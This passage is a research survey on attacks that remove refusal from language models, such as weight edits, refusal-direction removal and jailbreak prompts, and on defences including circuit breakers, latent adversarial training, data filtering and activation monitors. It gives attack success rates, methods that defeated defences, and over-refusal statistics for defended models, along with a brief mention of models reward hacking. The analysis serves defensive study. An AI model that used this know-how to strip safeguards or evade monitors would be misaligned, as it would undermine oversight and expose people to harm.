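Query counts matter when a company charges for requests or watches for repeated attempts. An attacker using Nullspace Steering already controls the model, so total computation is the better measure. For a 70B model, the Nullspace Steering paper reports 0.53 trillion arithmetic operations per success, compared with 0.44 trillion for AutoDAN and 0.62 trillion for ArrAttack.

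None of these totals can be right. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so one token through a 70B model takes

$$2 \times 70 \times 10^{9} = 0.14 \text{ trillion operations}.$$

The reported 0.53 trillion is enough to process fewer than four tokens. The 32 internal passes would take 4.5 trillion even if each processed only one token.

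A more realistic estimate assumes a request of 20 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, the longest the team allowed. The internal passes then take about 90 trillion operations, and generating the 1.8 answers per success takes about 32 trillion. The total is around 120 trillion, more than 200 times the published figure. The true number was probably higher, because the team switched off the caching that normally lets a model avoid recomputing earlier tokens. The formula in their appendix gives about 0.1 trillion operations per token for a model of this size, so it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

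The published figures don't establish whether Nullspace Steering uses more computation than AutoDAN or less. The team reports 0.58 trillion operations for Phi-3, slightly more than for the 70B model. Phi-3 is one fifth the size, and the attack used the same 32 internal passes and about two answers, so it should have needed roughly a fifth as many operations. The figures therefore can't all be too small by the same factor, which would have preserved the order of the attacks. Nullspace Steering takes little computation in either case, since a data-centre GPU of the type the team used can perform around 300 trillion operations a second at best.

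The team's link for Llama 3.1 70B leads to the base model, which had no safety training. But the team repeated the test on Yi-1.5 72B Chat, which is chat-trained, and GPT-4o rated 96.1% to 99.2% of the attacks on it successful. If those results hold, size alone does not protect a chat model from this attack.

The rival attacks scored almost the same on the two large models. For example, AutoDAN reached 74.0% on AdvBench with Llama and 73.9% with Yi. If the Llama model really had no safety training, the scores would probably differ, so the team may have tested the chat version and linked to the wrong file.

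### Baselines that disagree

However, similar scores on very different models are not reassuring. On HarmBench, Zhou and colleagues list AutoDAN's success rate as 71.5% on Mistral 7B and 0.5% on Llama 2 7B, which has much stronger safety training. Pramanik and colleagues list a similar rate on Mistral, 67.2%, but their rate on Llama 2 is 69.1%, more than 100 times Zhou and colleagues' figure.

Repeated attempts can't explain the gap. Pramanik and colleagues report about 13 queries per success for AutoDAN on this model, but 13 independent tries at 0.5% would produce at least one success only about 6% of the time. The difference in judges is a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues used HarmBench's trained classifier, while the GPT-4o judge in the other study was given the answer without the request. The two teams may also have selected different requests or run AutoDAN differently.

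An attack's lead over other attacks is therefore only as reliable as the baseline measurement. A new attack that succeeds 98% of the time on Llama 2 7B is a major advance over AutoDAN if AutoDAN almost always fails on that model, but a modest one if AutoDAN already succeeds on about 70% of requests.

### Results under defences

Pramanik and colleagues also tested Nullspace Steering against six defences. The defences alter or rewrite the prompt, add protective text to it, or change how the model picks tokens. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o (before the slash) and GPT-5 (after it).

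| Model | No defence | Average of six | SmoothLLM (most effective) | RPO (least effective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.0 / 93.0% | 55.8 / 39.8% | 40.0 / 25.0% | 82.0 / 61.0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 92.0 / 86.0% | 57.3 / 41.7% | 41.0 / 27.0% | 84.0 / 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 / 95.0% | 55.6 / 36.8% | 39.7 / 16.2% | 83.0 / 62.1% |

SmoothLLM runs the model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, and RPO adds an optimised protective text. These defences cut the attack success rate by about 35 to 60 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the judge. The success rates reported by different judges differ by 4 to 6 points without a defence and by 16 to 19 points on average with one, which suggests that defended models produce more borderline answers.

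The setting is somewhat artificial, because someone who can disable attention heads in a running model can also switch off a defence that rewrites prompts. The results would matter most for an attacker who can access a model's activations but not the software around it, and such attackers are probably rare.

Nullspace Steering's lead over ArrAttack is suspiciously regular. On Llama 3.1 70B, the lead is exactly 6.0 points in all twelve comparisons, which cover six defences and two judges. In the main tests without defences, judged by GPT-4o, it is exactly 6.0 points in ten of twelve comparisons and 5.0 in the other two. Separate measurements on a few hundred requests normally vary more than that, so the ranking of the two attacks deserves little weight until another team reproduces it.

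### Transfer to larger models

A weight edit affects only the model that the attacker edits, but the internal features behind it can help in choosing prompts for other models. Zhou and colleagues wrote 20 rewordings of each harmful request and scored them on Llama 2 7B by

$$\text{score}(x_i) = \cos\big(s(x_i), s(x)\big) - \lambda\, u(x_i).$$

Here $s$ is the activity of the features they associate with the task, $u$ is the total activity of the features they associate with the model's defences, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A rewording $x_i$ scores well if it keeps the task of the original request $x$ and produces little activity in the defence features. They then sent the highest-scoring rewording to the two larger Llama 2 models, whose internals they did not use.

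| Prompt sent | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Random rewording | 24.6% | 20.3% |
| Rewording most likely to work on the 7B model | 47.8% | 40.5% |
| Rewording with the best internal score | 58.6% | 51.2% |

Prompts transferred from AutoDAN reached 44.2% and 38.6% on the two models, and those from GCG reached 31.6% and 24.8%. Using internal features added about 11 points on each model. But trying the rewordings on the small model and keeping the one most likely to succeed added roughly twice as much, and this requires no knowledge of that model's internals.

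This is close to the easiest case of transfer, because the three Llama 2 models share a training recipe and probably refuse in similar ways. The requests may also have been easier than those in the 2024 study, where plain requests succeeded 0.5% of the time on the 13B model and never on the 70B model.

### Whether the answers are any use

Most of these success rates count answers that a judge considers harmful, whether or not they would help someone do harm. The StrongREJECT classifier comes closest to measuring how much an answer would help, and Ben-Tov and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the answer scored at least 0.65 out of 1 on it.

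The tests of Nullspace Steering were weaker in this respect. An answer of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, is too short for detailed instructions on most subjects. The team also measured fluency and toxicity, but a fluent, toxic answer can still be wrong. Their example of a successful attack on the 70B model is a rambling reply to a request about kidnapping, and the reply confuses who is holding the victim.

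Subspace Rerouting can also produce strange answers. In one published example, Llama 3.2 1B answers a request about car theft in the character of a fictional wizard and offers a plan modelled on a spell. Winninger and colleagues checked ambiguous answers by hand, which should make their success rates more reliable than a keyword count, but doesn't mean the advice would work.

Accuracy is hard to test directly, because grading instructions for a weapon requires an expert and may itself be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the models' accuracy with their original accuracy. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, so a high success rate doesn't show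 that the answers are correct.

The eight jailbreaks were mostly prompts, so the result may not apply to weight edits. A prompt attack rewrites the question or surrounds it with other text, either of which can distract the model, while a weight edit leaves the question unchanged. The 2024 edit barely changed scores on most ordinary tests of ability, but the unedited models did not refuse those questions. A better test would be to train a model to refuse arithmetic, remove the refusal with a weight edit, and grade its answers.

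Removing refusal lets a model use the knowledge it already has but doesn't give it new knowledge. In the results described earlier, multiple-choice tests on hazardous science suggested that refusal can hide intact knowledge, but silencing targeted neurons in Llama models removed many refusals and added little useful harmful content.

This limits the harm from the small models in these tests, and means the same attack would matter more on a more capable one. If the cost of the 2024 edit grows in proportion to model size, editing a model ten times the size of a 70B model would cost about $50 in computing. Money would be a small obstacle, provided that a single direction still controlled refusal in the larger model.

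## Training models so that refusal survives internal attacks

A developer who knows how attackers switch off refusal inside a model can do the same during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. In ordinary adversarial training, the developer repeatedly runs an attack such as GCG while the model trains, and teaches the model to refuse the prompts it finds. Each search for prompts is slow, but the developer can skip it by directly making the internal change that a successful prompt would cause.

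### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses what happens after refusal fails, rather than refusal itself. A prompt can get past refusal in many ways, but the model still has to process harmful content internally to write a harmful answer. If training disrupts the internal states involved in that processing, the method of attack should matter less.

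The method needs a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activation on text $x$ and $h'(x)$ the activation of the model in training. The losses on harmful and ordinary text are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0, \cos(h(x), h'(x))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \|h(x) - h'(x)\|_2.$$

The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_s$, pushes activations on harmful text away from their old direction, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on $\mathcal{L}_s$ and ends with equal weight on both.

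If the original activation is $(3, 4)$, the first loss reaches zero at $(4, -3)$, which is perpendicular to it. In thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the loss pushes the activation away from its original direction without specifying a new one or making the model refuse. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that models with circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish when a clear refusal would serve the user better.

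The training needs the model to enter harmful internal states, which a model that refuses well seldom does. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the harmful request from training examples and kept the harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues, the CASPER team, class the method as a defence guided by causal analysis. That description fits only loosely, because Zou and colleagues chose the states by the text that produced them, not by intervening on the model.

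On Llama 3 8B, training lowered the average attack success rate over ten test settings from 38.1% to 3.8%. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer worked on 84.9% of requests before training and 3.3% after. The success rate of manipulating refusal directions in the activations fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, changed little, from 8.05 to 8.00. However, the model refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real conversations, up from 2.2%. A model trained on texts from one category of harm was also less protected against categories unlike it.

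The following month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against these models, using an attack that alters the vectors representing the prompt's tokens. Zou and colleagues had measured a 9.6% success rate for this type of attack on Llama 3, and Schwinn needed only a few simple changes to the attack. Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to realistic attacks on language models. The attack does seem realistic for models with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can feed the model any vectors they like.

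### Training against disturbed activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attack the model's activations while they train it. Split the model into a lower part $f$, which turns a request $x$ into activations, and an upper part $g$, which turns activations into an answer. For each harmful request, an optimiser looks for the disturbance $\delta$ of limited size that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ most likely:

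$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta), \tilde y\big).$$

Training then changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the refusal $y$ despite the disturbance:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta^{*}), y\big).$$

This training requires no theory of how refusal works, because it uses the gradient to find the most damaging disturbance. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once, but only at the tokens of the request. The table gives their attack success rates for Llama 3 8B.

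| Attack | Original model | Refusal training alone | With disturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplied opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Extra refusal training accounts for most of the gain in three of the four rows. The last column also includes disturbances to the input vectors, so its results can't be attributed to the internal disturbances alone. The whole procedure took nine times the computation of refusal training. On Llama 2, R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, took more than 6,500 times the computation of refusal training. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that jailbroke the finished Llama 3 model.

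The training can reduce a model's usefulness slightly on one test and severely on another. Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B followed 96% of harmless requests after training, down from 98%. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested the method on the same model with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and found that the share it followed fell from 72% to 10%.

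### Training without the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, train models against a known harmful disturbance, the loss of the refusal direction, instead of searching for one. They first checked that real attacks have this effect. Under GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks, activations moved against the refusal direction in all three models they studied. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working.

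The reset is weaker evidence than it looks, because raising that component makes models refuse even harmless requests and so might restore refusal whatever the attack had changed. Yu and colleagues also argue that losing the direction is close to the worst possible disturbance, because it usually did more damage than 99 random ones. That is weak evidence in a space of several thousand dimensions, and an optimiser like the one in latent adversarial training would probably find a more damaging disturbance.

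Their training objective doesn't need the stronger claim. With $H$ for the activations on a harmful request $x$, $R$ for the refusal component and $y$ for a refusal, they minimise

$$-p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x, H - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_u \mid x_u)\big].$$

Training removes the component for a share $p$ of the harmful requests and runs the rest normally. The last term trains the model on helpful answers $y_u$ to harmless requests $x_u$. The direction moves as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. A forward pass is one run of the model, and recomputing the direction adds about half a pass to each training step. By their count, latent adversarial training uses 11 forward passes per step and R2D2 uses 2,566.

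The table gives attack success before and after training, averaged over three judges.

| Model | Direction removed | GCG | PAIR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 → 10.4% | 27.1 → 13.3% | 29.9 → 11.5% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 → 21.1% | 63.5 → 16.6% | 69.7 → 21.8% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 → 18.8% | 61.4 → 11.6% | 38.4 → 8.8% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

The results in the first column are the least surprising, because they come from the attack that the training simulates. The GCG and PAIR results are better evidence, since neither attack appeared in training. Some GCG suffixes still succeeded by making the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow set of instructions they used to compute the direction.

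They also tested the Llama 3 model released by Sheshadri and colleagues. GCG succeeded less often against it than against their own model (9.1% of requests), but removing the refusal direction still worked on 45.0%. A model trained against one kind of internal disturbance can therefore remain vulnerable to another. Sheshadri and colleagues limited the size of each disturbance and applied it at four layers, whereas removal acts at every layer, which may explain why it still worked.

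Coalson and Hong left refusal-feature training out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results. That counts against the exact figures. The idea itself has a successor in DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose. It removes the direction at random layers and random tokens:

$$h' = h - Q_\ell M_{\ell,t}\, r (r \cdot h),$$

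where $Q_\ell$ and $M_{\ell,t}$ are each 1 or 0 by chance for layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Some training examples also start with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to refuse partway through. Xie and colleagues tried recomputing the direction during training, found the results unstable, and fixed it in advance. They report that attack success fell by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

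### Longer refusals

Most refusals are short and similar. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction that an attacker can find and delete. They had GPT-4o write refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned three models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary exchanges.

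| Model | Refusals after removal, original | Refusals after removal, retrained | MMLU, original → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9 → 59.6 |

The test was fair within its scope, because Abu Shairah and colleagues computed new directions on each retrained model, tried them all, and kept the one that reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of the answers coherent. Removing the direction also harmed general performance more than it had before retraining. It cut the retrained Llama 2's MMLU score by a further 4.6 points and nearly doubled the smallest model's perplexity.

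They conclude that the refusal signal has spread over many dimensions, but it may instead have moved later in the text. The attack takes its direction from the prompt, before the answer starts, and in a model trained to begin with a neutral overview, the refusal signal need not appear until the overview ends. Either explanation would produce the results in the table. The scoring is also generous, since the judge classified answers only as safe or unsafe, and an incoherent answer can easily pass as safe. About 11% of the retrained Llama 2's answers were incoherent after the direction was removed. For ordinary users, the visible drawback is that refusals are longer.

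A developer could also try to hide the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights to replace the usual refusal signal with a set of random substitutes, and corrects the later components so that they still respond to the signal in its new form. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the refusal score after the direction was removed by only 2.16 points. On Gemma 2 9B, the gain was 14.70 points, with a larger loss of usefulness and about the same rate of harmful output.

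### Removing one direction after another

Training without a single direction leaves the model free to rely on some other single direction. Coalson and Hong borrow a term from engineering and call ordinary refusal "fail-open", because the model complies when one part fails. To make it fail closed, they search for a direction that controls refusal, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. Then they search again, remove both directions, and continue for ten rounds. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the directions found so far, the removal is

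$$h' = h - QQ^\top h.$$

On harmless requests nothing is removed, and a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original's.

Coalson and Hong compared this with other trained defences on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, under six prompt attacks. The table shows their results averaged over the models.

| Defence | Attack success | XSTest requests followed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
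| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Training to refuse after a harmful opening | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| Ten directions removed in turn | 1.6% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

Coalson and Hong's models resist attacks slightly better than models given latent adversarial training, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The gain in usefulness is clearer, though part of it may come from training on 200 other XSTest requests. Their models still refuse about one in five harmless requests of this kind, compared with about one in thirteen for the original models. The training also had one conspicuous failure, against an attack that scrambles the request's word order, which still worked on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B.

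Their internal test bears on the 2025 work on several refusal directions. Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B raised attack success from 0% to 1%. They also trained a version by removing only the newest direction in each round. This version also acquired several directions that could induce refusal, but removing all ten raised attack success to 97%. Having many refusal directions therefore doesn't protect a model unless it can still refuse when the others are removed. The 1% result calls for caution because the test removed the same directions that were removed during training. Five of the ten were also barely active on any prompt, so it is unclear what produces refusal once the first five are removed.

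### Suppressing attention hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned their finding about attention hijacking into a defence that needs no training. While the model reads a prompt, the defence considers everything that attention heads copy from the user's text to the template tokens before the answer. It picks the 1% of these contributions with the highest attention scores and shrinks each to a tenth of its size:

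$$Y' = 0.1\,Y.$$

The defence doesn't require identifying which part of the prompt is a suffix, so it runs on harmless prompts too. The utility columns give the win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval (a set of everyday instructions) and accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | GCG success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3% | 65.6 → 63.4% | 56.7 → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3% | 35.2 → 34.2% | 57.5 → 56.9% |
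| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7% | 54.3 → 52.7% | 67.3 → 66.7% |

All three models start at 60% because Ben-Tov and colleagues selected 1,500 GCG prompts for each model so that 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. The starting figure therefore does not measure how vulnerable the models are, but the falls from it are real and the losses in usefulness are small.

Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test the defence against an adaptive attack. They made all the suffixes beforehand on unprotected models and did not search for new ones with the suppression switched on. They also report no comparison with shrinking a random 1% of the contributions. That control matters especially for GCG, because Zhao and colleagues found that replacing a single token often breaks a working GCG prompt. Some of the fall may therefore come from disturbing a fragile attack rather than from suppressing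 hijacking.

### Whether a known mechanism helps the attacker or the defender

When a defence relies on a published mechanism, attackers know what to target. Barez and colleagues give the example of a monitor for known features, which an attacker can evade with inputs that don't activate those features. Hijacking suppression is vulnerable in the same way, because the work that introduced it also added hijacking to GCG's objective.

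But defenders can use the same description to produce training cases, with much less computation than running attacks would take. Secrecy would do little to protect open-weight models anyway, because anyone with the weights can compute the refusal direction for a few dollars. Truong's small gain on Llama 3 suggests that disguising the direction is also hard. Barez and colleagues don't think the risk justifies restricting interpretability research, since openness also lets outsiders find flaws. They recommend using several unrelated safeguards and testing them before deployment against adversaries who know exactly how they work.

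Few of the published tests meet that standard. Coalson and Hong optimised GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh against every defended model, which is stricter than reusing old prompts, but they did not adapt the attacks' objectives to the defence. The defences held up well against these attacks. GCG succeeded on at most 4.5% of requests to any model with latent adversarial training and at most 3.0% with ten directions removed, compared with 17.5% to 59.5% for the original models. The evidence therefore favours the defender's use of the mechanism against prompt attacks, though one of the methods Coalson and Hong tested was their own.

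Results against direct changes to activations or weights are much less settled. Extended refusals remained effective after refusal directions were recomputed on the defended models and removed. But Xie and colleagues report that removing the refusal direction easily defeats earlier defences, including circuit breakers, which had looked strong in Zou and colleagues' own tests. Yu and colleagues' test of the model released by Sheshadri and colleagues also suggests this weakness, because removing the refusal direction worked about five times as often as GCG. Xie's and Yu's teams were each promoting their own defence, so these results need an independent check.

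Knowing a mechanism seems to let the defender build good training cases for it and for similar mechanisms. An attacker who can edit the model can choose a different mechanism, which the defender must already have trained against. An attacker limited to prompts has fewer options. The most universal suffixes tend to be strong hijackers, so a suffix that evades hijacking suppression may work on fewer requests, but confirming this would require searching for such suffixes on the protected model.

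## Protecting released weights and hosted models

A weight edit that succeeds 99% of the time is a serious weakness in a released model, but it doesn't directly threaten a hosted one, because users can't edit its weights. Anyone who downloads a model can also drop the filters the developer supplied, since these are separate programs that the model can run without. The developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them. If someone discovers a better weight edit a year later, it will work on every copy already downloaded.

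Attackers can only send prompts to a hosted model. The provider runs the model, so it can inspect the prompt, the model's activations and the answer, and it can improve these checks at any time. The provider loses this advantage if someone steals the weights, because the thief could then do anything that a person who downloads an open model can.

### How widely people share models without refusals

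*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face as "uncensored". The number of new ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. This growth began about a year before the 2024 weight edit, so the count must include models made in other ways, such as by fine-tuning.

The models averaged 15,461 downloads each, about 179 million in total. A few popular models account for much of this. The tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million, so the top ten made up at least 14% of the total. A typical uncensored model therefore probably has far fewer downloads than the average. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one program may download the same files many times.

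*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face by keyword, including terms in Chinese and Japanese, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. It found 12,360 repositories (published sets of files) connected with removing safety training. These were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges of several models, and 178 malicious datasets.

Compressed copies therefore outnumber originals by more than two to one. Compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware, and a copy in someone else's repository remains available if the original disappears. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Many people who use these models may never have removed a model's refusals themselves, or even chosen a model without them.

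### How far open models trail closed ones

The harm such copies can do depends on how capable the best open models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind closed models. He used an index that scores old and new models on a common scale, and found when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

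The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the true frontier longer.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a similar estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones, about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The same analysis found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the gap would narrow if both trends continued. As recently as August 2025, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cited estimates of six to twelve months.

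Even a hosted model that always refuses harmful requests therefore delays public access to most abilities by only a few months. After that, an open model can do about as much, and anyone can remove its refusals. However, an open model could match a closed one on general scores and still contain much less information about dangerous biology, and a developer can try to create this gap deliberately.

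### Training a model to resist tampering

One approach is to release weights that are hard to alter usefully. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack gains little. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the objective has the form

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

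The first term is high when the model shows the harmful ability after an attack, and the second is high when the model loses ordinary abilities before any attack. Latent adversarial training has a similar structure, but its simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing defenses against fine-tuning within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen. The best-known defense, TAR, resisted fine-tuning poorly in earlier tests, and it also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and hard to get working.

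A likely reason is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, and only short ones, because every training step includes a whole simulated attack. A real attacker can use different data or train for longer.

Unlearning may leave harmful knowledge in a model's weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares public models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge with their original versions, neuron by neuron. It concludes that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An attacker who fine-tunes such a model would only have to undo whatever hides the knowledge, rather than teach the model the subject again.

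### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning the material at all. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Experts chose its questions, which are not dangerous themselves, because people who could answer them would probably also know more dangerous things.

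The filter works in two stages. The first looks for words from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as being about the target subject, keeping documents that only share its vocabulary. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

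The researchers also tested a stricter filter that skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The classifier would have kept about half of the documents removed in the final phase, so many of the removed documents must have been harmless. The researchers preferred to remove too much, and they found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

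An attacker gains little by editing refusal out of a filtered model, because the model lacks the harmful information. The main test was therefore whether an attacker could teach it that information. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand, including models with circuit breakers.

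The result is impressive compared with a few hundred steps, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the training text. If the documents removed by the stricter filter were of average length, they contained over 40 billion tokens, so the attacker put back less than 1% of what was removed, and a more determined attacker could put back more. Filtering forces an attacker to train for longer and collect the right text, but it can't permanently stop the model from learning a subject.

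The result also may not hold for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped extending training once their unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The filter therefore only had to keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model that was not competitive even for its size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

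A simpler way round the filter is to put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use facts supplied this way. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model helped, because they disrupt how the model processes harmful text wherever the text comes from. But none of the tested defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the facts in the prompt.

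Filtering also works best against harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Writing a threatening message or a convincing scam takes little more than fluent language, which no developer can filter out. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it does not protect open models that people have already downloaded.

### Monitors that read activations

The provider of a hosted model can also run a probe on the model's activations at every token. The user can't see or change these activations directly. If the probe's score is high, the provider can stop the answer, run a slower check or send the conversation to a person.

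The probe adds very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For a model with 7 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe adds about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token to the model's 14 billion. A second language model that reads the whole conversation requires far more computation.

Companies now promote such monitors for other kinds of misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Developers may also be able to avoid some of the work of collecting labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap used single neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text, which generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained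 classifiers.

### The detection rates above 95%

In one of the strongest claims for detection, the CASPER team's 2025 systematisation, Zhao and colleagues report that causal features identify several kinds of misbehaviour with over 95% accuracy. To test this on jailbreaks, they made 500 prompts with each of GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and AmpleGCG, which generates GCG-style suffixes. They trained small neural networks on half of the GCG and AutoDAN prompts and an equal number of everyday requests from Alpaca, then tested them on all four attacks.

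The detectors measured different things. The table gives the range of their F1 scores across the four attacks and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| What the detector uses | Intervenes on the model | F1 score | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores from every layer | No | 0.977–0.997 | 0.12–0.14 |
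| Distance from average harmful and harmless activations | No | 0.946–0.992 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Similarity between neighbouring layers | No | 0.746–0.978 | 0.05–0.09 |
| Effect of removing layers | Yes | 0.712–0.923 | 1.92–2.85 |
| Effect of replacing tokens | Yes | 0.430–0.881 | 2.87–4.37 |

Only the detectors in the last two rows measure causal effects, and they were the slowest and mostly the least accurate. A detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.667 on this test, which is higher than token replacement scored on several attacks. Ordinary probes and distances gave the best results. Those results are good evidence that attack prompts leave a readable trace in the activations, but they don't show that causal analysis helps to find it.

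The test was also easy in several ways. Alpaca requests are everyday tasks, while all the attacks carry openly harmful requests from AdvBench, so a detector could do well by recognising harmful subjects. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, or harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, would have been harder. AdvBench has only 520 requests, so many of those in the PAIR and AmpleGCG tests had probably appeared in training, combined with a different attack. The test included no adaptive attacks, so it doesn't show how the detectors would perform against someone trying to evade them.

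The number of false alarms matters as well. The probe-based detector caught every attack. If a detector catches all $n$ attacks and raises $k$ false alarms, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2n}{2n + k}.$$

The detector scored 0.994 against GCG on Llama 2, so $k$ is about 1.2% of $n$. Since the test had as many harmless prompts as attacks, the detector flagged about 1.2% of the harmless ones. On Llama 3.1, it flagged 4.7%.

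Suppose one request in 10,000 to a hosted model is a jailbreak. Out of a million requests, a monitor with the better of these two results would catch all 100 attacks but also flag about 12,000 harmless requests. About 99% of its alarms would be false, so a provider couldn't block every flagged request without annoying many customers. But a monitor that needs little compute is still useful at this error rate, because the provider can send the flagged requests to a slower and more accurate check.

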